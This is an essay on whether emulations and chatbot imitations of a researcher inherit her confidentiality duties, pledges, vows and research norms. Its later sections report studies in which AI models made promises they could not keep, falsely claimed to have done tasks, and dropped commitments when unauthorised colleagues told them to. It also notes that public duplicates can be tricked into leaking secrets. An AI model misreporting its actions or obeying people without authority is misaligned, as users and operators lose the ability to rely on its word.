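On this approach the emulation is bound from the moment it wakes up. Its memory of signing wasn't enough to make it a party to the loan, but it matters a great deal here because it means the emulation knows that the results are secret, whereas a passer-by who found a diary might honestly be unsure whether it was private.

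American trade secret law leads to a similar result. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), a person misappropriates a trade secret if she discloses or uses it without consent, knowing that it came "from or through a person who owed a duty" to keep it secret. If the emulation is not Mara, it got the secret through her, and she owed that duty. If the emulation is Mara, it signed the agreement. The employer wins either way, so the court wouldn't need to decide whether the emulation is Mara.

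These laws bind persons, however, and a court might not count an emulation as one. The employer would then have to pursue the laboratory that runs it, and the laboratory also knows where the emulation's knowledge came from.

The duty that comes with knowledge is narrower than many signed agreements. Goff thought it doesn't cover trivia and generally ends when the information becomes public. If Mara agreed never to discuss anything about her employer, she must not discuss even the office kitchen, but an emulation that isn't Mara may.

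Suppose the Lima copy published all of the employer's results. On Goff's view, the secret would no longer exist, so the duty of confidence would end for Mara and both copies. The lower courts had held that Wright couldn't free himself by his own wrongdoing, so on their view the Lima copy would still be bound. But they gave no reason to hold Mara or the Oslo copy to a secret that someone else had revealed.

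Goff also held that a public interest in disclosure can outweigh the interest in secrecy. This matters to the colleague who hoped Mara's copy would speak up if the unpublished work turned out to be dangerous. But Goff thought the public interest may justify telling only a body that can investigate, not the newspapers. A bare allegation doesn't justify disclosure. The person who receives it must make what inquiries she reasonably can, and the allegation must be credible and come from an apparently reliable source. An emulation on a server may not be able to make many inquiries, which is a good reason to give it somebody outside the laboratory to report to.

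He left open why the duty exists. It may be an obligation of conscience that depends on how someone learned a thing, or confidential information may be a kind of property. The answer makes little difference for a faithful emulation, which has both the knowledge and Mara's conscience. It would matter more for an imitation that has no conscience but has the employer's results in its training data. If the results are property, the employer might be able to reclaim them from whoever holds the model, as an owner can reclaim stolen goods, without having to establish what the model knows.

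Part of this law is hard to obey even for people who want to. Courts have held that nobody may use confidential information as a *springboard* to get a start over others. Megarry imagined someone who learns in confidence that an important component should be made of aluminium instead of steel. She might have found this out herself in a week or a year, but she can't now forget it. She could commission someone else to make the discovery, without telling them about aluminium, but Megarry called this "artificial in the extreme". He concluded that in business the duty was more likely to be not to use the information without paying for it.

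Copying would make Megarry's artificial solution fairly practical. If a laboratory had scanned Mara before she joined her employer, it could start an emulation from that scan and set it the problem. American law permits independent derivation, and the emulation would never have heard of the secret. But if the person who sets the problem chose it because she knows that a solution exists, she has already given the emulation a useful hint.

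### Is making the copy already a leak?

Mara may have broken her confidentiality agreement just by letting the laboratory scan her. The scan gives the laboratory a file that contains what she knows about her employer's unpublished work, even before any emulation says anything.

One could argue that a brain scan doesn't breach confidentiality because nobody can read it. Lawyers have recently had a similar argument about AI tools. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that a solicitor in Britain admitted doing this. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), Judge Fiona Lindsley commented that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain and so breaches client confidentiality. She thought that closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot did not carry this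 risk.

The barrister Peter Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, points out that nobody argued this question before the tribunal, whose case was about invented citations, so the remark doesn't bind the High Court. But he rejects the defence that an upload is harmless because the system converts the document to lists of numbers. Researchers at Cornell have reconstructed text from such lists, and in some tests more than 80% of the reconstructions leaked something from the original. Fields thinks readability doesn't matter, and asks instead whether the information has passed out of the owner's control to a third party, and on what terms.

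In *United States v Heppner*, decided in February 2026, a judge held that a defendant's exchanges with a consumer AI platform were not privileged, partly because the privacy policy let the platform collect what users typed and disclose it to others. Copilot also processes documents on computers that the user doesn't control, but its business terms bar the provider from keeping them, training on them or letting staff read them. Fields therefore recommends checking whether any tool's provider reserves the right to let a human see the data.

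Mara's employer can ask the laboratory much the same question. The laboratory doesn't need to read the scan, because it can start the emulation and talk to it. If its staff are free to do that, or to sell the scan, Mara has probably disclosed the work by handing over the scan. If the laboratory has agreed not to question the emulation about her job, handing over the scan is more like leaving papers in a bank's safe. Fields adds that the law has never treated vulnerability to theft as a waiver of confidentiality. So if Mara had insisted on decent security, she would not have breached confidentiality when a burglar stole her scan.

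The American definition of a trade secret covers information however it is stored, which would presumably include a scan, but only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. An employer that let a laboratory scan its researchers without asking for any confidentiality terms might therefore lose its trade secret protection.

Some institutions already treat a trained system much as they treat the data it was trained on. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives approved researchers access to human genomic data under strict conditions. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) forbids them to share generative AI models trained on this data, or the models' parameters. According to *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by Washington University in St. Louis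 for its researchers, researchers using the data need approval before they train such a model and can't keep it once the project closes. NIH explains in a related notice that a model may memorise the data and leak it. These rules aren't about brains, and few people could memorise a genome, but an emulation could repeat what Mara had read.

Mara can leave her employer's files out of the material used to train an imitation of her, but nobody knows how to leave her memories of three years of work out of a brain scan. The scan will also include what she knows about her friend's illness and whatever her students have told her in private.

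So Mara has things to do before the scan:

- She should tell her employer, and agree with it on the terms under which the laboratory may hold the scan.
- She should get the laboratory to accept those terms in a form that the employer can enforce. They should cover who may run or question an emulation, and what happens to stored scans.
- She should leave a note for the emulation explaining which of its memories are confidential, and arrange for it to be able to sign an agreement of its own.

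All this matters most with a destructive scan, since Mara won't be there afterwards to correct a mistake.

It is less clear whether the employer may refuse outright. If Mara is dying and sees emulation as her only chance to survive, a veto would let a company deny her that chance for the sake of a product. Surgeons operate on people who know trade secrets without asking their employers, but a laboratory, unlike a surgeon, can question the brain afterwards. Terms that limit the questioning would remove most of that difference, so the employer seems entitled to insist on them but not on much more.

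### Four things that people call pledges

Mara also publicly pledged not to build a certain kind of system without outside review. People use the word "pledge" for several things, and each applies to a copy differently.

A *signed statement of opinion* is the simplest case. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. People who signed it said what they thought the world should do, but didn't promise to do anything themselves. If a signatory later took a job building such systems, people could call her inconsistent, but she wouldn't have broken her word. Her copy therefore inherits no obligation from the statement. It will probably share her opinion at first, but if it signed too, readers would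 be wrong to count the two signatures as independent judgements.

In March 2024, many scientists who use AI to design proteins went further and signed a list of voluntary commitments. One was to get synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the industry's standards for screening orders. These signatories did make a commitment about their own conduct, but it isn't obvious to whom they made it. Like Mara's pledge, it could be either a *promise* to colleagues or a *vow*.

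In *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, Crescente Molina (2023) describes a possibility between these two. On this account, only the promisee can release someone from a promise, but either side can end some other voluntary obligations. Molina calls these "commitments", in a much narrower sense than Hawley's. Someone who joins a political party owes it loyalty, and the other members can rightly blame her if she plots with its opponents. She can end this obligation by resigning. Molina argues that it still binds her until she gives notice, though many philosophers would object that nobody is really bound by an obligation she can cancel. Even if she gives notice, she may wrong her comrades by resigning in the middle of a political battle.

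If the protein scientists' commitments are of this kind, a signatory may withdraw openly, but she may not quietly order from an unscreened supplier while her name is still on the list. Inheriting such a commitment would put little burden on an emulation, since it could cancel the commitment immediately by telling people. This makes it easier to accept than inheriting a debt. The commitment would still be useful to the other scientists, because they would at least get a warning.

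The fourth kind is an *employer's policy*, which people can easily mistake for a promise by the staff. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", and says that the targets in its new safety roadmap are public goals rather than hard commitments. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive says that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

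In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the old commitment was never unconditional. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second extended the exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But many people took the commitment to be binding, Anthropic didn't correct them, and some now trust its other commitments less.

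No researcher at Anthropic broke a promise of her own merely because the company changed its policy. Someone who had joined the company because of the pause commitment may have felt let down, but she had never been the one who made it. If Mara had worked there, her emulation would have had no pause pledge to inherit. It would come under the policy only if it worked for the company too, and then under whichever version was in force. (The list kept by Anthropic has three newer versions, dated between 2 April and 26 May 2026.)

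Conversely, if Mara had told her colleagues "I won't work on this without outside review", and they had accepted her promise, a change in company policy would not have released her. So anyone deciding whether to trust a researcher's copy should find out what the researcher personally promised, because her employer's published policy is a poor guide to that.

### A vow and a copied conscience

Suppose Mara's pledge was a vow, and she made it because her conscience required it. Her emulation has the same conscience, but that may not put it under the same vow.

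This is partly right, because Mara's reasons for the vow would apply to the emulation even if she had never vowed anything. But a vow is supposed to add something to the reasons behind it, so that it still holds her when those reasons begin to look weaker. Suppose that in two years a rival company is close to building the system, and a persuasive colleague argues that waiting for a review would only make things worse. Mara can reply that she has already settled the matter, but it isn't obvious that the emulation can.

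If Alida Liberman is right that vows are resolutions that allow no exceptions, the emulation probably can break Mara's vow. A resolution is at least partly a state of mind, and a good enough scan would reproduce it. The emulation would be resolved from its first moment, and giving in to the colleague would be as weak-willed as it would have been for Mara. If Kyle Fruh is right that vows are voluntary obligations without a promisee, somebody has to take on the obligation, and only Mara did. The emulation remembers vowing and may well feel bound, but it is remembering something Mara did.

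There is a good reason to hope that vows don't pass to copies. A lender could release an emulation from an inherited loan, but nobody could release it from an inherited vow. If Mara's vow passed to her copies, every copy, and every copy of a copy, would have to live by a rule she adopted one afternoon, and none of them could ask anyone to lift it if the world changed. Mara accepted that risk when she made the vow, but only for herself.

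Even if Mara's vow doesn't pass to her emulations, she would break it by having one build the system for her without review. Someone who has sworn not to build a thing without review can hardly order another to do so. So if Mara agrees to a scan, she should refuse to let the laboratory use her emulations for that work.

Mara's pledge offers no protection if the laboratory ignores her wishes. A laboratory that wanted her skill without her scruples could keep whichever emulation agreed to break the pledge. People who knew about the pledge and saw her name on the project would then be falsely reassured. Whoever runs the emulation should at least have to tell them that it isn't bound by the pledge.

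### Whoever does the research

Mara should report disappointing results because she does research, not because she signed anything requiring it. This is an instance of Hawley's point that people can have commitments because of their roles. If her emulation does research, the norm applies to it for the same reason, and not because it inherited a commitment from Mara. Readers who see only the successful experiments will draw the wrong conclusions whether Mara or her emulation left out the failures.

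It is harder to say what the emulation should do about work Mara did before the scan. Suppose she ran an experiment three times, it failed twice, and she hasn't published the results. If the emulation joins the project and writes the paper, it has to report the failures even though Mara ran the experiment, because an author owes readers an honest account of the evidence she knows about. If the emulation gives up research to translate novels, reporting the failures is up to Mara. But if the scan destroyed her, the emulation may be the only one who knows about them. Telling her co-authors would take it a few minutes, just as phoning the student would.

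An emulation might object that it never chose to be a researcher. The laboratory may have started it to do research and given it no other way to earn its running costs. This would be a serious complaint against the laboratory, and might justify refusing to work. But it wouldn't justify publishing misleading results, since the readers misled would have done nothing to the emulation.

Some norms would need adjusting, because scientists developed them assuming that different researchers have different minds. A second person should check a result partly because she may notice what the first missed. A week-old emulation would probably miss the same things, and it remembers hoping the result was true. A journal that won't let Mara review her own paper shouldn't let the emulation review it either, at least until the two have worked apart for a long time. If the emulation publishes an idea that Mara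 had before the scan, it should credit her, even though it remembers having the idea. Otherwise readers may think two people reached it independently.

### People who took part in her studies

Suppose Mara interviewed forty patients for a study. She promised them that only her team would hear the interviews, that she would destroy the recordings after five years, and that she would send them the results.

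Whether the emulation inherited the first promise hardly matters, because strangers have no right to go through a patient's medical history. By consenting to the study, the patients made an exception for certain people and purposes, and the emulation wasn't among them. Similarly, NIH doesn't let researchers give controlled-access genomic data, or data derived from it, to any person or organization not identified in their access request unless it approves in writing. Mara's emulation already remembers the interviews, but it shouldn't use or discuss them until the university has given permission, and the patients too if their consent forms didn't allow for new team members.

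The promise to destroy the recordings after five years is harder to apply to copies. Nobody expects an interviewer to forget her interviews, so a running emulation shouldn't have to either. But somebody could start a stored scan ten years later and ask it about the patients. The patients could reasonably say that the scan is more like a recording than a memory, and that the laboratory should delete it along with the tapes or at least seal it. The rule that researchers can't keep a trained model after the project closes makes sense for ordinary software. Applying it to a running emulation could mean killing a conscious being to protect a data set, when restricting what the emulation may say would be enough.

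Sending out the results, like examining the thesis, is a task that somebody needs to do once. But the patients are better off than the student, because a university usually takes responsibility for what its researchers promise participants. If the scan destroyed Mara, the university would still owe the patients their results, and it could ask the emulation to write the letter. Mara could also have warned the patients. If a study begins after she has decided to be scanned, the consent form should mention the scan.

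### Which commitments reach the copy

The table assumes an accurate emulation that has not ratified anything. "If it is Mara" means the answer depends on the theory of identity.

| Commitment | What it rests on | Is the copy bound? | On which views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed confidentiality agreement | Mara's signature | Only if it is Mara | Also on Lewis's theory and stage theory, even with several copies |
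| Duty of confidence and trade secret law | Knowing that the information is secret | Yes, while it stays secret, unless the public interest requires disclosure | Every theory of identity, if the law treats the copy as a person |
| Pledge as a promise to colleagues | Mara's word and their acceptance | Only if it is Mara | As for the signed agreement |
| Pledge that either side can cancel | Mara's word, until she gives notice | Only if it is Mara, and it could withdraw openly | Molina's account of commitments |
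| Pledge as a vow | A resolution, or a voluntary act | Yes at first, if a vow is a resolution; otherwise only if it is Mara | Liberman's view for the first answer, Fruh's for the second |
| Signed statement of opinion | Nothing, since Mara undertook nothing | No | Every view |
| Employer's safety policy | Working for that employer | Only while it works there | Every view |
| Norms on reporting results | Doing research | Yes, while it does research | Every theory of identity, if roles can confer commitments |
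| Privacy of study participants | The limits of their consent | Yes | Every theory of identity |
| Tasks promised to participants | The word of Mara and her university | Only if it is Mara, though the university remains bound | As for the signed agreement |

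## Can today's AI imitations of people hold commitments at all?

Nobody can yet make the accurate emulation that those answers assume. In *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, Karpus and Strasser (2025) consider it as far-fetched as teleportation to make a replica that keeps everything about a person's psychology. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone will upload a mind soon, if ever. Even the more hopeful researchers speak of it as decades away.

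Imitations are different because companies already sell them. Suppose a firm builds a chatbot called AskMara from Mara's papers, emails and recorded talks, and her students use it for advice. A user asks about unpublished work at Mara's employer, and AskMara describes the results. It sounds just like Mara, but it isn't obvious that it has broken a promise, or that a chatbot could break one.

### Building AskMara

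The firm would start with a general language model. Iglesias and colleagues describe two ways to personalize such a model. In *fine-tuning*, engineers train the model further on text by or about Mara, so that it keeps its general command of language but answers more as she would. In *retrieval*, they give the model a store of documents to consult when someone asks a question. Engineers could also include the material about her in the instructions the model reads before it answers.

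The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed to an early AI imitation of himself, DigiDan. Karpus and Strasser describe how researchers, including Strasser, built it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 on his writings. Even experts found it difficult to tell its answers to philosophical questions from Dennett's own, and people who weren't philosophers did no better than chance.

Neither method can supply a promise that nobody wrote down, such as the one Mara made to the student in the corridor. But retrieval can be better than memory for written promises. If the store includes Mara's loan agreement, AskMara can quote the interest rate, which she has probably forgotten.

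An imitation based on surveys would have even less information about Mara's promises. Researchers often call an imitation of a particular individual a *digital twin*. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built each twin from a volunteer's answers to 500 questions about personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and similar topics. A twin of Mara built this way might include evidence that she is conscientious, but not that she owes anyone 90,000. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin a "lossy representation", because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

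The data can't supply lasting intentions either. If Mara intends to examine the thesis on Thursday, she will get up that day and go. An ordinary chatbot runs only when somebody writes to it, and it carries nothing over to the next conversation unless its operator has given it a memory. AskMara may hold a record of Mara's intention, such as an email saying she intends to go, without having the intention itself.

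### How much of the person gets through

Peng and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether digital twins answer as their originals would. In 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury goods, they questioned 1,784 people whose earlier answers they already had. They put the same questions to each person's twin and compared the answers on 164 outcomes. They also tested models given less information about the person, or none.

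| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and religion | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If Mara answers 5 on a seven-point scale and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. Random answers score 0.629, so the twins' 0.748 is just 0.119 better than random. The 486 answers beyond the demographic ones raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could be due to chance.

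Correlation is a harder test. It measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too. The extra answers did help, but Peng and colleagues note that a correlation of 0.197 is about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. A twin of Mara would mostly answer as a model expects a woman of her age, education and politics to answer.

Earlier results were more encouraging. According to Peng and colleagues, one team interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and reported that their twins predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers. But that team's data aren't public, and the models' training data may have included such well-known surveys. *Synthetic Personalities* cites similar figures from an interview-based study, in which twins made from interviews scored 0.83 and models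 given only demographic facts scored 0.74. The twins scored lower, 0.66, on economic games, in which people typically make choices about money that affect someone else.

The result also depends on how researchers measure the match. The interview team compared each person's answers with the twin's across many questions, whereas Peng and colleagues compared many people on each question. A model can do well on the first measure by predicting that most people approve of honesty and dislike taxes. To do well on the second, it has to predict which people care more about honesty than others do, and someone deciding whether to trust a copy of Mara needs to know how she compares.

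*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing. It found that a low average error often meant only that a model was guessing near the average for everyone. GPT-4, an older model, did best, and only for some traits. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that more data about a person isn't enough, because the hard part is working out which of her earlier answers are relevant to a new question. Newer models and better methods may do better. But for now, Mara's record of never leaking anything is weak evidence that AskMara won't.

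### Do models keep their word?

People can make and keep promises without being like Mara, so AskMara might still be good at keeping its own promises. Researchers have begun to test this on general assistants, but not on imitations of particular people.

A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" usually can't, because it won't run tomorrow unless the user writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use that term for promises of later action that nothing in the system can carry out. They sent 293 requests, such as reminders and callbacks, to four small open models and to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, the small ones promised the impossible or falsely claimed to have done something in 45.9% of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4% of cases, but it also labelled the replies, including its own.

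GPT-6.1 Sol mostly avoided failures by declining or asking a question. Even with a scheduling tool, every model sometimes promised a reminder and then didn't set one. Telling the small models that they ran only when the user wrote to them cut their failures nearly in half, but it made no difference when they had a scheduling tool and failed to use it.

Keeping a promise also involves knowing who can cancel it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six models in 1,440 scripted episodes set in a company's chat channel. In a typical episode, the assistant promises Alice to book a room once the agenda is final. Then Alice, a colleague she has put in charge, another colleague, her manager or a bot tries to cancel the promise. The right answer follows the ordinary rule that only the promisee, or someone she or the company's policy authorises, can release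 a promisor.

The models went wrong in several ways:

- Some forgot. One small model, Llama 3.1, failed to do what it had promised in 64% of the runs where nobody had cancelled anything.
- Some carried on after a valid release. Another small model went ahead in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled, often having replied that it understood.
- The larger models gave in to the wrong people. Without a policy on who could cancel, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a colleague with no say in the matter told it to.

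A one-paragraph policy raised the share of cases GPT-6.1 Sol got fully right from 50% to 81%. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, got 49% with the policy alone and 83% when it also kept a written ledger of its promises. So a model may keep its commitments fairly well if it has a rule to follow and a place to write things down. However, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents that do well on single tasks can drift from their commitments over a long interaction.

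### Slivers, stand-ins and tools

Philosophers who write about AI imitations of people mostly ask whether making one is permissible and whether the original person lives on in it. Their arguments also bear on promises, though applying them there is a further step.

In 2024 John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed five conditions under which it is permissible to create and use a "digital duplicate" of someone. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* lists them as consent, at least some positive value, transparency, harm mitigation and contextual integrity. Contextual integrity rules out sending a duplicate where people are entitled to the real person, so a duplicate could hardly stand in for Mara if the student was counting on Mara herself. In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) interpret Danaher and Nyholm as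 saying that duplicates can't copy a person's identity or conscious perspective, and so can only act as that person's proxies or agents.

Karpus and Strasser see a closer connection between duplicates and the original. Following Parfit, they treat psychological connectedness as a matter of degree. If connectedness doesn't require consciousness, an unconscious chatbot that draws on Mara's beliefs and preferences could extend at least a "sliver" of her personhood. If it does, the chatbot could still pass slivers of her on to the people who talk to it, much as a book does.

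Slivers are much too common to carry debts, however. On this view, a reader who sincerely adopts Mara's opinions from her papers may also have a sliver of her, and nobody would send him her loan statement. So even if AskMara does extend Mara a little, the lender needs something more. (Karpus and Strasser don't claim otherwise.)

Iglesias and colleagues assume that today's language models have no subjective experience, agency or intentions. In what they call *Relation-D*, a model reproduces the pattern of a person's memories, beliefs and desires without experiencing any of them. In their example, a novelist with Alzheimer's disease has written 80% of her last book. She fine-tunes a model on her work and leaves it a detailed outline, and her husband runs it after her death. If the ending is one she would have endorsed, they think it fair to say that she finished the novel through the model,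 although the model intended nothing.

The example helps to separate fulfilling a promise from being bound by it. If the novelist had promised the book to a publisher, the model might deliver it, as a courier or a printing press might. The publisher's claim would still be against her estate, and he would have no complaint against the model if it produced nonsense.

In *I Contain Multitudes*, D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski expect people to have several duplicates for different purposes. One type, the *project surrogate*, would carry on someone's work after her death, perhaps acting on its own. They think it would presumably need her relevant "beliefs, values and commitments", but not her intimate memories. They leave open who would be responsible for what it did.

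*Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest statement of a common position, from an international group of researchers. An earlier version, *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025), came out of an experts' meeting in Singapore in September 2025. The group argues that people should treat duplicates as tools for particular contexts, and should judge each use by its likely harm and whether that harm is proportionate. It adds values such as transparency, appropriate access and permission to use the person's information. These requirements all apply to the people who make and use duplicates, which fits the view that duplicates are tools.

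Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen's *From AI SIM to AI Twinning* instead places digital representations of people on a spectrum that runs from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. Adding more data would not make AskMara an emulation, because an emulation runs the same internal process as the brain it copies, and more of Mara's emails would only improve AskMara's guesses about what she would write.

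### If AskMara can't owe anything

There is a strong case that AskMara has no commitments. On Owens's definition, to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation. If Iglesias and colleagues are right that the model has no intentions, its "I promise" has the form of a promise but is not one.

It is also hard to say what the debtor would be. Peng and colleagues gave a general model a different text to read for each volunteer, rather than training a separate model for each. If AskMara works the same way, it is a file about Mara plus a model that may be answering as somebody else a moment later. When the firm replaces the model with a newer one, the file stays the same, and nobody would think a debt had moved from one model to the other.

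On this view, AskMara was unreliable when it revealed the employer's results, but not untrustworthy, because on Hawley's account only something with commitments can be untrustworthy. The employer has no more reason to feel betrayed by AskMara than by a filing cabinet with a faulty lock. The people who gave it the results or let strangers use it may still be responsible.

Mara is responsible for the leak if she gave the firm her work emails, and she may have broken her agreement by handing them over, before AskMara disclosed anything. Karpus and Strasser add that if people claim ownership of what their replicas produce, they must also accept responsibility for its effects. So if Mara takes credit for AskMara's good ideas, she is also responsible for its leaks.

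If a stranger built AskMara from stolen emails, the leak isn't Mara's fault. Karpus and Strasser observe that the more closely a replica resembles someone, the more inclined people may be to hold her responsible for it, even though she never agreed to it. They find this "rather repugnant". Their discomfort seems right, since a forgery victim doesn't owe more because the forger was skilled.

The firm that built AskMara is responsible for its handling of the emails. Iglesias and colleagues imagine a duplicate sophisticated enough to keep private information private. D'Alessandro and colleagues reply that an all-purpose duplicate in public use invites attack, because users can trick it or learn things from what it refuses to discuss. If AskMara talks freely about every project except one, the user knows which project matters. It is safer to leave the secret out of the system, and a firm that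 didn't do so was careless.

**The operator** may be someone other than the builder, such as Mara's university. It decides who can talk to AskMara and can switch it off, so its duty begins at the latest when it learns of the leak. If the builder had assured the university that the system contained nothing confidential, the university could reasonably pass some of the cost back.

Language models fill gaps with plausible text, so AskMara might invent a result that happens to be correct, even though nothing in its data came from the employer. Nobody would have disclosed a secret, but the user may think somebody has, and the employer may suspect Mara. Karpus and Strasser recommend that replicas disclose that they are digital and how strong their connection to the original is. A notice that AskMara often guesses wouldn't stop the rumour, but Mara could cite it in her defence.

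The researchers who made DigiDan handled this sensibly. They agreed with Dennett not to give third parties access to it or let it outlive him, and they deleted it after his death. They made these commitments themselves and didn't ask DigiDan to promise anything.

### If AskMara can owe something

The opposite view begins with Hawley's point that a commitment isn't a state of mind. If that is right, AskMara's lack of feelings and intentions doesn't settle whether it has commitments.

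Computer scientists have long defined commitment without reference to feelings. Tang and colleagues, following earlier work on groups of interacting programs, describe a commitment by who owes what act to whom, under what condition, within what time, and what would release the debtor. Wei and colleagues use a shorter version, with the assistant as debtor and Alice as creditor. A system with a ledger and the right tools can do most of what people expect of a promisor. It can say it will book the room, book it when the agenda is final, and refuse to cancel if Alice's manager tells it to. Alice can rely on this and plan around it.

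One objection is that the definition assumes what it should prove. A parking machine prints "valid until 6 pm" on a ticket, and drivers rely on it. But if a warden fines a driver at 5 pm, the driver's complaint is against the council. The assistant's promise to Alice may likewise be the company's promise, which the assistant only delivers.

Suppose the company that operates the assistant wipes the assistant's ledger to save money. Alice hasn't released anyone from the promise, so under Wei and colleagues' rule someone still owes her a room. The assistant no longer has any record of the promise, but the company can still book the room. If the promise were only the assistant's, the company could end it by deleting a file, a power no promisor has. So the company must be committed too, and it is hard to see what the assistant's commitment adds.

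It might add more if the operator couldn't take away the system's records and resources at will. The A-corp, a company that would own property and that AI systems would run, is a proposal of this kind. Nobody has suggested anything like it for AskMara, which has no money and loses its place in the conversation when the user closes the window.

Even if AskMara can make commitments, it doesn't follow that it has Mara's. Mara signed the confidentiality agreement before AskMara existed, so AskMara would have to ratify it. The firm could arrange that in a minute by adding "You have agreed to keep your employer's work secret" to AskMara's instructions. AskMara might then refuse to discuss the work and say that it had given its word. But the firm wrote that agreement into the instructions and can delete it at any time. This is worse than the laboratory that starts fifty emulations and keeps the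 one that signs most readily, because that emulation at least read the terms and accepted them.

So even on this view, AskMara probably hasn't broken a promise when it reveals the employer's results, and the employer's complaint is against the same people as before.

A secret that someone tells AskMara directly is different. Suppose a colleague asks it for advice about a job offer and says that nobody must know. AskMara replies, "I won't tell anyone", and the next day it mentions the offer to another user. If AskMara can hold commitments, it has broken one of its own. It is untrustworthy on this matter, and the colleague has reason to doubt its word about other things. The firm is also at fault, because it offered AskMara to the public as a confidant without checking whether it could keep secrets.

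Secrecy should be the easiest promise for a simple chatbot to keep. Without a memory, AskMara can't remind the colleague of his interview, but it can't tell anyone else about it either. The firm, however, may store the conversation and train the next version of AskMara on it. AskMara has no control over that, so its "I won't tell anyone" could be true of everything it does itself and still mislead him. He needed a promise from the firm about its records, and he could have checked its terms for one before he mentioned the job.
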